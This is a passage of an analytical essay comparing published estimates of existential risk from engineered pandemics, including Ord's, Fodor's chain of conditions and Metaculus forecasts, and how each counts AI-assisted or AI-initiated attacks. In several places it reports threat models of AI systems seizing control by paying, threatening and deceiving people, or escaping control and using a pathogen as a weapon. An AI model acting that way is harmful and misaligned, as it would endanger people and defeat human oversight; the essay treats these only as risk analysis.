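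Readers can examine Ord's claims about survival, motives and the spread of biotechnology, but not his private reasons for thinking that a pathogen could overcome the obstacles, which is the most disputed step of the argument. If the public arguments persuaded a reader that the risk was one in 1,000, the reader would have to trust Ord's judgement for the remaining factor of about thirty. His silence is weak evidence in either direction, because an honest author would keep quiet whether he knew of a real danger or had only heard an alarming idea that specialists could have refuted if he had published it.

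Ord himself said that people shouldn't simply trust those who claim to have heard scary things. He considers it a real challenge for the community to work out what to believe under these conditions, but he proposed no solution. Experts could test the hidden reasons in a closed review, but readers would then have to trust the reviewers.

### Where AI fits in the table

Ord's estimate for AI is easier to examine because he gives its factors. He puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, in line with surveys of AI researchers and the public. If they do, he thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future, which makes the overall risk 10%. He supports the 20% by noting that the people trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult. He adds that someone who put the overall risk from AI at 2% wouldn't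 be very far from him, given how much depends on judgement.

Ord thinks that an AI system that took control from humanity might keep people alive because they are useful or interesting to it, and he would still call that an existential catastrophe. In the interview he described AI systems gaining power by paying, threatening and deceiving people. If an AI system started an attack with an engineered pathogen, the attack would fit the AI row by its cause and the pandemic row by its means, and the table's labels don't make clear which row would include it.

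An AI-assisted attack would count as an engineered pandemic, not as the work of unaligned AI. In the book's discussion of pandemics, Ord writes about falling costs and spreading skills without singling out AI. His one in thirty therefore included help from AI only to the extent that he expected it as part of general progress in biology.

Aird found it hard to tell what the AI row covers. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but he writes that "there are other threats too", including a slow handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. He doesn't list these threats in the row for other risks. Aird saw three possibilities: the one in ten includes them, Ord thinks them negligible, or he thinks them substantial but didn't estimate them. In the third case, his estimate of the total danger from AI would be higher than one in ten, and some of the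 excess could be AI-assisted attacks.

### The 2024 lecture

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), a talk to effective altruists four years after his book came out, Ord repeated his figures of one in thirty for pandemics, one in ten for unaligned AI, and one in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. He gave no new figures, saying that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction.

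Rounding this coarse can hide substantial changes in risk. If the risk from engineered pandemics rose by half, from one in thirty to one in twenty, the change would look small on a scale of factors of ten.

Several of the changes he described for pandemics were bad. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and the early unity against it soon gave way to political division. Britain and especially the United States spent disappointingly little afterwards on defence against future pandemics. In 2020 he had halved his total from one in three to one in six, partly because he expected near misses to frighten people into acting. He now called Covid a warning shot that had produced less of a response than experts expected. That is some evidence for a higher figure, though Covid came nowhere near ending humanity, and a worse scare might have more effect.

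Other changes were good. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, though experts had expected it to take at least two. Ord was also hopeful about sequencing methods that can detect an unknown pathogen in a sample, and about cleaner indoor air. Both would help against engineered pathogens as well as natural ones. The speed of the vaccines lowers the estimate partly because it showed that defences were already better than people had realised. Ord drew a similar distinction for climate change, between danger that humanity had reduced and danger that was never as great as people had feared.

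In the lecture, Ord called gain-of-function research one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had most concerned him in the book, but in the 2020 interview he had told Wiblin and Koehler that not much of the risk came from it. The two statements are compatible if laboratory accidents often cause very deadly pandemics but seldom ones from which humanity can't recover. He also said in the lecture that Covid may well have come from a laboratory, and that credible investigations were about evenly split.

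Ord also discussed AI under the heading of pandemics. He thought that biology had probably benefited from AI more than any other science, and warned that faster progress could bring new risks sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. He also thought that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, might help malicious people cause a catastrophic pandemic. He doesn't regard this as a new kind of danger, because biotechnology was already spreading and language models only make it spread faster. But he expects them to raise the risk from bioterrorism unless developers remove these abilities from future systems.

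Ord treats AI-assisted attacks as part of the pandemic risk, so in effect they fall under his one in thirty. If chatbots became much more useful to attackers, he would have to raise that figure but could leave his one in ten for unaligned AI unchanged. He doesn't estimate AI's share of the one in thirty. It may be small if AI mainly brings forward a danger that would have come anyway. For example, if AI moved the date when enough people have dangerous skills from 2060 to 2050, and the yearly risk were constant after that date, the number of dangerous years before 2120 would rise from 60 to 70, and the risk would rise by about a sixth. AI would add much more if it gave people abilities they would otherwise never have had, or if the earlier date left no time to build defences.

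For unaligned AI, Ord welcomed the move from game-playing systems to language models in some respects, because language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong and aren't inherently agents pursuing goals. The race between large technology companies worried him, but governments' new interest in regulation encouraged him. He was speaking about a year after the release of GPT-4, so his assessments of AI and pandemic risk don't account for the capabilities of later models. In a later podcast interview, The Trajectory's *Toby Ord*, he discussed how developers train and deploy advanced AI, but the published summary gives no probability for AI or for pandemics.

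## Other individual estimates since 2020

Ord did not break his estimate of one in thirty into factors, so a reader who thinks it too high cannot tell which part to dispute. In a 2020 critical review of *The Precipice*, James Fodor broke the risk into five factors and multiplied them, getting an estimate about 17,000 times smaller than Ord's. Several people close to Ord have since given estimates of about 1%.

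### Fodor's five conditions

Fodor argues that five conditions must all hold for an engineered pandemic to drive humanity extinct in the next hundred years. He estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
| People become able to make it within the century | 10% |
| Some person or organisation makes and releases it | 20% |
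| Governments fail to contain it in all major countries | 10% |
| Medicine fails to stop it in time | 10% |

The product is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

or one in 500,000. Fodor puts the lowest probability on the biology. He takes about 7,000 people as the fewest who could keep the species going, so a pandemic would have to lead to the deaths of more than 99.9999% of humanity. Like Ord, he notes that European civilisation survived the Black Death. He also thinks that biologists understand living things too poorly to give a pathogen whatever properties they like.

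Fodor rejects Ord's suggestion that a state might want a deadly new pathogen as a deterrent. He argues that a government can prove it has a nuclear bomb by testing one, but to prove it had such a pathogen, it would have to reveal enough for its rivals to prepare a defence. He also argues that the spread of biotechnology, which Ord treats as a source of risk, helps to protect against disease. As more people learn a technique, more of them can use it to detect and cure disease, and far more researchers work on preventing disease than on causing it. He was surprised that Ord had not mentioned this.

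Fodor warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously. He first described each condition in words, then set "very unlikely" at 1%, "unlikely" at 10% and "slightly less unlikely" at 20%. These choices matter a great deal because the five probabilities are multiplied together. If "unlikely" meant 20%, the result would be eight times higher. If all five probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 51% to reach Ord's one in thirty, and about 7% to reach Fodor's result. Over five conditions, that difference compounds to a factor of 17,000.

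Some of his discounts may also overlap. He doubts that an extinction-level pathogen is possible partly because people could quarantine the infected, then cuts his estimate by another factor of ten because governments would probably contain such a pathogen. His 10% chance that medicine fails assumes that governments have already failed in every major country. Laboratories would struggle to work at all in those conditions, so the chance that medicine fails too is probably well above 10%.

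### Aird's replies

Aird, who compiled the database of existential risk estimates, disagreed with much of Fodor's reasoning. He pointed out that Fodor had estimated extinction, whereas Ord had estimated existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse. But Aird didn't think this explained much of the gap. Ord seems fairly optimistic that survivors would rebuild, and Fodor already counts humanity as lost once too few people remain to sustain it. A reader more pessimistic than Ord about recovery could accept all of Fodor's reasoning about extinction and still put the risk of existential catastrophe near one in thirty.

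Aird also objected that a single chain of conditions leaves out other routes to the same outcome, including ones nobody can predict. Fodor considered one other route, a huge pandemic followed by a nuclear war, but saw no reason why the pandemic would lead to the war. Extra routes can't close the gap unless at least one is far likelier than the route Fodor described. A hundred more routes, each as likely as his, would raise the total only to about 0.02%.

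The choice of conditions can change an estimate even when one person supplies all the probabilities. Fodor's review contained a similar chain of conditions for unaligned AI. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put his own probabilities into it and got about 1%. He then revised the chain because he expected many AI systems that might act together, where Fodor had imagined one, and got about 8%.

Another reader disputed Fodor's claim that few people want such a weapon, noting that some have tried to develop catastrophic biological weapons. Someone replying to this reader was uneasy that Fodor had listed the obstacles publicly, the same concern that had led Ord to withhold some of his reasons.

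Fodor gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at essentially everything within the century. He multiplies this by 10% for each of three further steps, in which AI gains the power to take over, has a reason to do so, and causes extinction or keeps permanent control. The result is 0.05%, 250 times his figure for engineered pandemics. Ord's figure for AI is only three times his figure for engineered pandemics.

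Because of this ratio, it matters whether Fodor would count an AI-initiated attack as an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. His pandemic chain requires "some person or organisation" to release the pathogen, so a release by an AI system would belong to his AI chain. If 1% of his AI risk came from pathogens, counting it as pandemic risk would add 0.0005%, more than twice his whole estimate for engineered pandemics. Help from AI to human attackers would raise his probability that people become able to make the pathogen, but he doesn't discuss such help.

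### Thorstad on Ord's text

Thorstad criticises Ord's estimate of one in thirty but gives none of his own. He searched Ord's discussion of pandemics passage by passage for an argument that would support that estimate. He argues that most specialists doubt that biological risks threaten humanity's existence this century, so anyone who disagrees needs detailed and strong arguments. In his view, Ord mostly offers facts that the sceptics already accept.

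Ord concludes from past laboratory escapes that even the strictest containment isn't good enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic like the influenza of 1918 or worse. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks such pandemics carry a one-in-thirty chance of ending humanity's prospects. He also accuses Ord of choosing the frightening details of the Soviet bioweapons programme, such as its staff, stockpiles and accidents, and leaving out how little it achieved. He quotes a weapons expert who concluded that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord gives deterrence a single sentence, although states already have a much more precise deterrent in nuclear weapons.

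In discussing small groups, Ord asks what will happen once enough people can cause a global pandemic that a cult like Aum Shinrikyo is among them. Thorstad objects that Ord asks a question instead of giving an argument. He says the history of cults bears on whether anyone would want to end humanity, but Ord needed to show that biotechnology will make such people able to do it. Thorstad also quotes a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who call it a myth that terrorists are seeking biological weapons for mass killing. They expect any attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios suggest.

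Thorstad is right on the narrow point that the text does not support the number. Fodor made the same complaint, and Ord says in the book that his probabilities rest on more than the arguments in its chapters.

Jefferson and colleagues describe the most likely attack, while Ord's figure concerns the worst attack in a hundred years, so it doesn't follow that the risk is much lower. If the century brought a hundred attacks, each with a 1 in 3,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects, the risk over the century would be 3.3%, which is Ord's figure. An expert who predicted a crude, limited attack each time would still be right 2,999 times out of 3,000.

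A reader of Thorstad's series also questioned the claimed expert consensus. By this reader's count, one instalment described the views of experts in general but relied on a group of health researchers at King's College, a panel that one of them had convened, and a paper by David Sarpong and colleagues. These sources are evidence that some specialists are sceptical, but they are not enough to establish what most specialists think about the year 2100.

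Ord's best defence is that a very low figure also needs support. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 must be 99.99% sure that, until 2120, nobody will acquire the means to end humanity, or nobody who has them will use them, or the defences will hold. Physicists in 1920 did not know about nuclear fission, so they could not have ruled out the atomic bomb with that confidence. When Thorstad demands extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, he assumes that the high figure is the extraordinary one, but near-certainty about the next hundred years is also a strong claim when the technology is changing this fast.

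The defence gives a reader grounds to reject one in 500,000, but none for choosing 3% over 0.3%. Ord also cannot rely on it for natural pandemics, where humanity's long survival is evidence for a low figure. Thorstad asks why Ord did not go below one in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and remarks that nobody thinks 10,000 repetitions of Covid would include one existential catastrophe. A reader replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them much deadlier than Covid. That is a fair reply, but neither Thorstad nor the reader estimated how many would be deadly enough to cause one.

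AI has no part in Thorstad's argument about Ord and pandemics. He discusses AI in other instalments of the series, as a separate danger.

### MacAskill, Snyder-Beattie and 80,000 Hours

The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism with Ord, reports in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that experts he knows typically put the chance of an extinction-level engineered pandemic this century at around 1%. Because this summarizes other people's opinions, its weight depends on how many experts he had in mind and whether they formed their views independently. The figure is about a third of Ord's, but it covers only extinction, and its period ends twenty years earlier.

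MacAskill's own estimate may have been lower. A copy of Aird's database, *xrisk questions*, includes a 1% estimate of existential risk from all causes this century, taken from an earlier interview with MacAskill. That total leaves no room for a 1% risk from engineered pandemics alone, so either he had changed his mind by 2022 or he was passing on the views of people more worried than he was. In the book he treats a takeover by AI mainly as a question of whose values will govern the future, and engineered pandemics as a cause of extinction. An AI-initiated pandemic would fit both discussions.

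Andrew Snyder-Beattie, co-author of the 2017 paper on extinction by disease, went on to run the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In an interview recorded in August 2025, he put the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1–3% "in our lifetimes". The calculations in the 2017 paper gave no more than 0.027% a century, but he and Millett had used deliberately low assumptions, so those results were not his own estimate of the risk.

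His phrase "our lifetimes" is vague. If it means about fifty years and the yearly risk stays constant, his range becomes 2% to 6% a century. Ord's 3.3% lies inside that range, but Ord also counts permanent collapse, so Snyder-Beattie may be more pessimistic than Ord about extinction alone. The interviewer for 80,000 Hours said that Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its "four pillars" plan could cut the risk by at least half. If the 1–3% assumes that nobody carries out the plan, success would lower it to 1.5% at most. As worded, his estimate covers a biological catastrophe from any source, so it includes AI-assisted and AI-initiated attacks without separating them.

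80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on choosing careers that do good, has updated its profile *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* with figures for 2026. The profile reports that some researchers put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe within a hundred years above one in 10,000 and perhaps as high as one in 100. A note lists Ord's estimate of 3%, which is above this range. 80,000 Hours thinks the best available estimates come from the 2022 forecasting tournament, for which it gives a range of one in 50,000 to one in 100 for extinction. The low end of that range is a fifth of the one in 10,000 in the profile's summary.

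80,000 Hours accepts part of the sceptics' case. It calls the possibility of extinction a matter of "reasonable debate", directs readers to Thorstad's posts, and notes that many past state and non-state weapons programmes failed because of practical difficulties that better biotechnology probably does less to remove. Like Ord, it suspects that deliberate attacks are a greater danger than accidents. It argues this partly by analogy with past events, since accidents that killed more than 10,000 people are very hard to find, but wars and genocides have often killed that many.

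This profile discusses AI more than the other estimates do. 80,000 Hours thinks an existential catastrophe from AI is more likely than one from biology, and it describes two links between these risks. First, AI may help people cause a pandemic. 80,000 Hours cites research in which AI models outperformed most expert virologists on a test about laboratory work, and notes that those models are now several generations old. Second, an AI system that escaped human control could use a pathogen as a threat or a weapon, which would take fewer resources than launching a nuclear missile. 80,000 Hours doesn't quantify either link or explain whether it counts a pandemic started by an AI system as an AI risk or a biological risk.

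### Grilo's extrapolation from past epidemics

In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo tried to use historical data instead of opinion. He took records of epidemic deaths from 1500 to 2023, corrected them for deaths missing from the early records, and calculated the share of humanity that died of epidemics each year. The average was 0.24%, and the highest was 10.3%, in 1520.

He then fitted a Pareto distribution, a form of power law, to the worst years. Under this distribution, the chance that the share of humanity killed in a year exceeds *x* is

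P(X > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*a*

where *a* is the exponent, as in the 2017 paper's calculations, and *m* is the smallest share the formula covers. Extinction means a share of 1, so its yearly probability is simply *m*^*a*. Grilo repeated the fit many times with different cut-offs, using all the years at first and only the two worst at the end. The table gives five of his results, with the equivalent for a century at constant risk.

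| Deaths in the mildest year included | Extinction risk per year | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of humanity | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1.3% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 7.3% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 7.4% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 10.1% | 1 in 10³⁴ | effectively zero |

The results vary this widely because they depend on so few years. The six worst all lie between 1519 and 1548, when European diseases were spreading in the Americas. Dropping three of them, 1546 to 1548, raises the estimate elevenfold. With only 1519 and 1520 left, the fitted line is so steep that anything much worse is practically impossible, because those two years had almost equal death rates. Grilo thinks the very worst years should count most, but that two are too few to be conclusive. He concluded that extinction by pandemic is possible on this evidence, whereas his earlier analyses had given astronomically small chances for war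 and terrorism.

The high results can't be right for natural pandemics, given how long humanity has survived, unless the danger has grown enormously. Readers gave reasons why the method might overestimate the risk. One had fitted a power law with a cut-off to the same records, which matched them well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme events. Another pointed out that no large population is now isolated from everyone else's diseases, as the people of the Americas were in 1500. Grilo's own guess for extinction by a natural pandemic is below one in ten billion a year, more than a million times lower than his model's highest result.

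The reader who mentioned the Americas also said that the method misses the larger worry of pandemics that people create. Past epidemics offer some information about these, because an engineered pathogen would spread along the same travel routes and meet the same health services. But nobody in the record designed a disease to kill as many people as possible. Grilo observed that epidemic deaths, as a share of humanity, have tended to fall since 1500 even as technology became cheaper and more powerful. For most of that period, technology affected epidemics through sanitation, medicine and travel, and hardly anybody could have used it to make a pathogen worse. The trend is therefore good evidence about natural disease but weak evidence about attackers. The calculation can't include AI's effect, because AI has no history of causing epidemics.

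### How independent the figures are

| Estimate | Outcome and period | Probability | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Extinction by engineered pandemic, 100 years | 0.0002% | Separate estimate of 0.05% |
| MacAskill's experts | Extinction-level engineered pandemic, this century | About 1% | Not separated |
| Snyder-Beattie | Extinction by biological catastrophe, "our lifetimes" | 1–3% | Not separated |
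| 80,000 Hours | Extinction by biological catastrophe, 100 years | 0.01–1% | Described, without a number |
| Grilo's model | Extinction by epidemic, per year | From almost zero to 0.08% | Absent |

Ord's 3.3%, the Oxford survey's 2%, the 1% of MacAskill's experts and Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% are close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if the four groups had worked separately. Sandberg and Bostrom ran the survey at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord later worked on his book and where Millett and Snyder-Beattie worked when they used the survey's 2%. MacAskill, who also worked at Oxford, co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has interviewed him, Ord and Snyder-Beattie and includes Ord's, the survey's and the 2017 paper's estimates in its list. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, Snyder-Beattie's employer.

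A little arithmetic shows how much such ties can matter. Suppose that *n* estimates are equally uncertain, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of the estimates is then as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Four estimates with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation between these forecasters, so 0.7 is only an illustration, but it would be surprising if it were near zero. People in this circle have read the same papers, and some have probably heard the same private reasons for concern that Ord declined to print. If those reasons are sound, the whole group is right together, and if a specialist outside the group could refute them, the whole group is wrong together.

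Selection bias makes this worse, since people who consider the risk negligible seldom publish a number. The sceptical figures aren't independent of Ord's either. Fodor chose his probabilities to show how far he disagreed with Ord, and he might have picked different ones if he had never read Ord's book.

When Aird launched his database in 2020, writing as MichaelA, he worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a number partly because others have, and later readers mistake the repetition for confirmation. He said the Oxford survey had probably influenced his own change of career, though it was one informal questionnaire, then twelve years old. He expected people to rely on Ord's figures in the same way for perhaps another dozen years. To reduce this risk, he offered readers an empty spreadsheet to fill in with their own probabilities before looking at anyone else's.

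According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, Beard and his two co-authors compiled their collection of estimates between 2017 and 2020, and Aird then combined it with others to make the database. Aird last updated the database in May 2023, so it doesn't include Snyder-Beattie's statement.

Some estimates also change when people copy them. The entry for synthetic biology in *xrisk questions* gives Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate as 0.0001%, a hundredth of the 0.01% they published. 80,000 Hours gives their range as 0.0001% to 5%, but the 5% is their probability of a pandemic that crosses their threshold, not of one that ends civilisation.

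*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives a 5% chance that a severe engineered pandemic would delay the arrival of AI that can do nearly all human work cheaply. It cites the Oxford survey, Ord and the 2022 tournament, among others, and finds that the experts "seem aligned" on single-digit odds over the next couple of decades. But the tournament's 3% was for a pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity by 2050, while Ord's 3% was for one that ends humanity's prospects by 2120. The two figures match only because the tournament's forecasters were much less worried than Ord. The paper also restates Ord's figure as a chance of extinction.

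Its reasoning includes a step that the other estimates lack. A pandemic released by advanced AI couldn't delay that AI's arrival, so the paper notes that any such cases the forecasters had in mind would have to be subtracted from the total. None of the forecasters had published how many such cases they had included.

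## Metaculus forecasts that divide a global catastrophe among causes

Ord and most other individual estimators give a separate probability for each danger. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus can instead estimate the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause and then divide it among the causes. Tamay Besiroglu wrote the questions for this, known as the Ragnarök series, in October 2018.

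### Three questions and their product

In the opening question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay 2018), users estimate the chance that the population will fall by that much within any five years before 2100. For each cause, they then estimate the chance that such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to that cause, and the chance that a catastrophe with that cause will cut the population by at least 95%. Besiroglu calls a 95% fall near-extinction and allows up to 25 years for it, so deaths from famine and disorder after a pandemic count as well as deaths from the disease.

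The three answers multiply:

P(near-extinction by biotechnology) = P(catastrophe) × P(biotechnology, given a catastrophe) × P(95% fall, given a biotechnology catastrophe)

For each question, Metaculus displays a community forecast, which is roughly the median of users' answers. As of October and November 2025, 413 people had answered Tamay's opening question, 422 had answered the one on AI's share (Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018)), and 225 had answered the one on biotechnology's share.

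| Community forecast, autumn 2025 | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 35% | 35% |
| Share due to this cause | 22.8% | 25% |
| **Product: catastrophe due to this cause** | 8.0% | 8.75% |
| Chance that it cuts the population by 95% | 8% | 30% |
| **Product: near-extinction due to this cause** | 0.64% | 2.6% |

Users thought biotechnology and AI were about equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Their forecasts make AI four times as likely to cause near-extinction because they expected an AI catastrophe to be far deadlier, as respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey did. Newer forecasts barely change this. The Metaculus community still gave AI 25% in June 2026, and by September 2026 it had lowered biotechnology's chance of a 95% fall in population to 7%, which makes the product 0.56%.

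Forecasts varied widely around these medians. In 2025 the middle half of the answers to Tamay's opening question ran from 10% to 60%. On Metaculus, the range was 15% to 35% for biotechnology's share and 10% to 66.6% for AI's. Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives a 1.5% to 21% chance of a biotechnology catastrophe and a 1% to 40% chance of an AI catastrophe.

The shares also change over time. On Tamay's question, the median for AI fell from 35% in October 2024 to 25% in June 2026. Another 100 people answered in that period, so newcomers may have lowered it. Biotechnology's share on the same question fell from 27% in November 2024 to 23% the following July, though only three more people had answered. Most of that fall probably came from users who changed their minds, or from the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent answers.

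### Forecasts weighted by track record

Metaculus also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to users with better records on resolved questions and corrects for over- and underconfidence. It doesn't publish the full method, and on open questions most visitors see only the community forecast. Besiroglu published weighted figures for the Ragnarök series in June 2022 and September 2023.

| Cause | Catastrophe, 2022 | Catastrophe, 2023 | Near-extinction, 2022 | Near-extinction, 2023 |
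|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Biotechnology | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

In 2023 he also gave natural pandemics a 0.62% chance of causing a catastrophe, but no figure for near-extinction.

Both AI figures doubled in fifteen months. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time probably explain some of the rise, though Besiroglu gives no reason for it. Biotechnology's figure stayed at 0.07% because two changes cancelled out. The chance of a biotechnology catastrophe fell by about a third, while the chance that such a catastrophe would lead to near-extinction rose from 3.2% to 4.6% (calculated by dividing one column by the other).

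An older version of the table, apparently from about 2021, gave biotechnology and nuclear war the highest probability of causing a catastrophe, at 4.18% each, with AI just below at 3.99%. By September 2023 the biotechnology figure had fallen by almost two-thirds. Besiroglu published only the products of the overall probability of catastrophe and each cause's share, so readers can't tell whether skilled forecasters had become less worried about biotechnology or had lowered their estimate of catastrophe in general and given AI a larger share.

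He seems to have updated the numbers in the 2023 table but not all of his commentary on it. He writes that, if the causes are independent, the figures imply about a 17% chance of catastrophe and 1.9% of near-extinction, but the 2023 figures give 12% and 3.7%. He also names nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe, although AI's figure is now more than twice that of either.

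The weighted forecast and the community forecast disagree far more about biotechnology than about AI:

| Near-extinction by 2100 | Biotechnology | AI | AI's figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, September 2023 | 0.07% | 3.39% | 48 |
| Community, autumn 2025 | 0.64% | 2.6% | 4 |

The dates are two years apart, so a change of opinion could explain some of the ninefold gap for biotechnology. The gap used to be smaller. Around the start of 2021, the community's answers were 24%, 26% and 5%, which multiply to 0.31%, and the older weighted table had 0.17%. Since then the community's figure has doubled and the weighted one has more than halved, so "the Metaculus estimate" for engineered pathogens is ambiguous unless the writer says which figure is meant.

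The weighted forecasts should be more reliable if forecasters' skill on short-term questions carries over to questions about 2100, which nobody can check yet. The forecast probabilities of a catastrophe from biotechnology and from natural pandemics add up to 2.1%, close to the superforecasters' 1.8% in the 2022 tournament.

Ord's one in thirty is almost 50 times the weighted 0.07%. His wider definition and longer period explain only part of the difference, because near-extinction also includes disasters from which the survivors rebuild.

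Metaculus also has a question on human extinction by 2100. A forum user complained that the forecasts contradicted each other, since the community gave extinction well under 1% and the Ragnarök answers implied a much higher chance of a 95% fall in population. Another user, who put the two at 0.5% and 3.5%, replied that they are consistent if about one in seven such falls leads to extinction. Applied to the weighted 0.07%, that ratio would put extinction by biotechnology at 0.01%. But the ratio for biotechnology may well be lower, because AI supplies most of the risk of a 95% fall, and an AI system that had killed 95% of humanity might deliberately kill the rest, which a pathogen could not do.

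### Where an AI-designed pathogen would fall

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule for the AI question, which covers a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". A companion question on when an AI catastrophe would happen uses almost the same words, "principally due to the deployment of AI system(s)".

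The matching rule for biotechnology is in *If there is a biotechnological or bioengineered organism catastrophe this century* (Metaculus 2019), another question about dates. The catastrophe must be "principally due to the deployment of biotechnologies" or bioengineered organisms. Its examples are an engineered virus and a gene drive aimed at people. A gene drive is a genetic change built to spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

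A catastrophe caused by a pathogen designed with AI would involve deploying both an AI system and a bioengineered organism, so its classification depends on the word "principally", which neither rule defines. An AI-assisted attack would most naturally count as biotechnology, because people chose to release the organism and AI was one of their tools. The title of the AI question supports this reading, since it refers to an AI "failure-mode", and an AI system that helps an attacker as asked hasn't failed in the ordinary sense. But the rule itself refers only to deployment, which could include deliberate misuse. If an attacker with no training relied on AI for nearly everything, a reader could reasonably call either AI or biotechnology the principal cause.

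An AI-initiated attack is as hard to classify here as in Ord's table. Most forecasters would probably attribute it to AI, but someone answering only the biotechnology question, which gives an engineered virus as its first example, could easily count it as biotechnology. If both groups count it, adding the two products counts it twice.

The 38 people who had answered the Metaculus question about dates put a biotechnology catastrophe, if one happens, at around March 2052. By then, AI may have had a part in designing nearly every engineered organism. If any substantial use of AI were enough to attribute a catastrophe to AI, nearly all of biotechnology's share could move to AI, even if forecasters expected the same events.

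Where AI-initiated attacks are counted also affects the estimates of severity. Suppose that AI systems start one in ten of the catastrophes that forecasters have in mind under biotechnology, that half of those lead to a 95% fall, and that only 3% of the others do. The average is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 3% = 7.7%

which is close to the community's 8%. Moving the AI-initiated attacks to the AI question would leave biotechnology with 3%. Nobody has asked forecasters what they included, so the large difference in severity between the two causes could partly reflect how they sorted such cases.

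Laboratory accidents raise a smaller difficulty, because "deployment" fits a weapon better than a microbe that escapes. If investigators couldn't establish whether a pathogen was natural, as with Covid, they also couldn't tell whether the catastrophe belonged under the biotechnology question or the one on natural pandemics.

Other forecasting questions define more precisely which disasters count as caused by AI. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* describes a pair of Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions that exclude any disaster a person ordered the AI to cause. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, one question about a billion-dollar AI disaster requires the AI to take part in the decisions, so helping someone develop a weapon would not count. A Metaculus question about AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people is broader. It includes events that would have been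 extremely unlikely "but for" AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year, and an AI-assisted attack could meet that test. Each of these rules would classify some pandemics differently from the Ragnarök wording, so the questions' probabilities can't be combined with the series' shares.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

One collection of the community's answers, which dates from after the series gained questions on natural pandemics and "other" risks, has these shares:

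| Cause, if a catastrophe occurs | Community share |
|---|---|
| AI | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Biotechnology | 27% |
| Other | 21% |
| Natural pandemic | 11% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| Total | 132% |

The forecasts for the five causes from 2018 add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the two causes added later. Users evidently didn't lower the earlier forecasts to account for them.

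Different groups of people answer each question, and the site doesn't require their answers to be consistent. In October 2025, 422 people had answered the AI question and 182 the nanotechnology one (Metaculus). Only 18 people had answered the question on the chance of a 95% fall for natural pandemics (Metaculus), and 30 the one for "other" risks (Metaculus), in copies of those pages from some time after they opened.

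The median forecasts for each cause could add up to more or less than 100% even if the same people forecast every cause and each person's shares add up to 100%. Suppose one forecaster splits her probability evenly between AI and biotechnology, another between AI and nuclear war, and a third between biotechnology and nuclear war. The median for each of the three causes is 50%, for a total of 150%.

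More than one catastrophe could also happen before 2100. A reader of Besiroglu's figures gave the example of a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060, where both causes could deserve a "yes". *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports a median date between 2035 and 2037 for an AI catastrophe, if one happens, about fifteen years before the median date for a biotechnology catastrophe. Users who count only the first catastrophe would therefore give biotechnology a smaller share than users who count any catastrophe.

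A simple correction is to divide every share by 1.32, which lowers biotechnology's share from 27% to 20.5%. This assumes that users overstated every share by the same proportion and that only one catastrophe can happen, and neither assumption is certain.

The same problem undermines one reader's inference from the weighted figures. The forecasts for the separate causes added up to about 14%. He thought the forecast for any catastrophe was the same, so he asked whether forecasters saw almost no danger from unknown sources. Someone replied on behalf of Metaculus that the weighted forecast for any catastrophe was higher than 14%, though lower than the community's 24%. Another reader warned against reading much into such differences, because different users had answered each question.

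### Why answer honestly about 2100?

Forecasting sites usually reward accuracy. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a common method, a user who reports the probability *p* scores ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. If she believes that the true probability is *q*, her expected score is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

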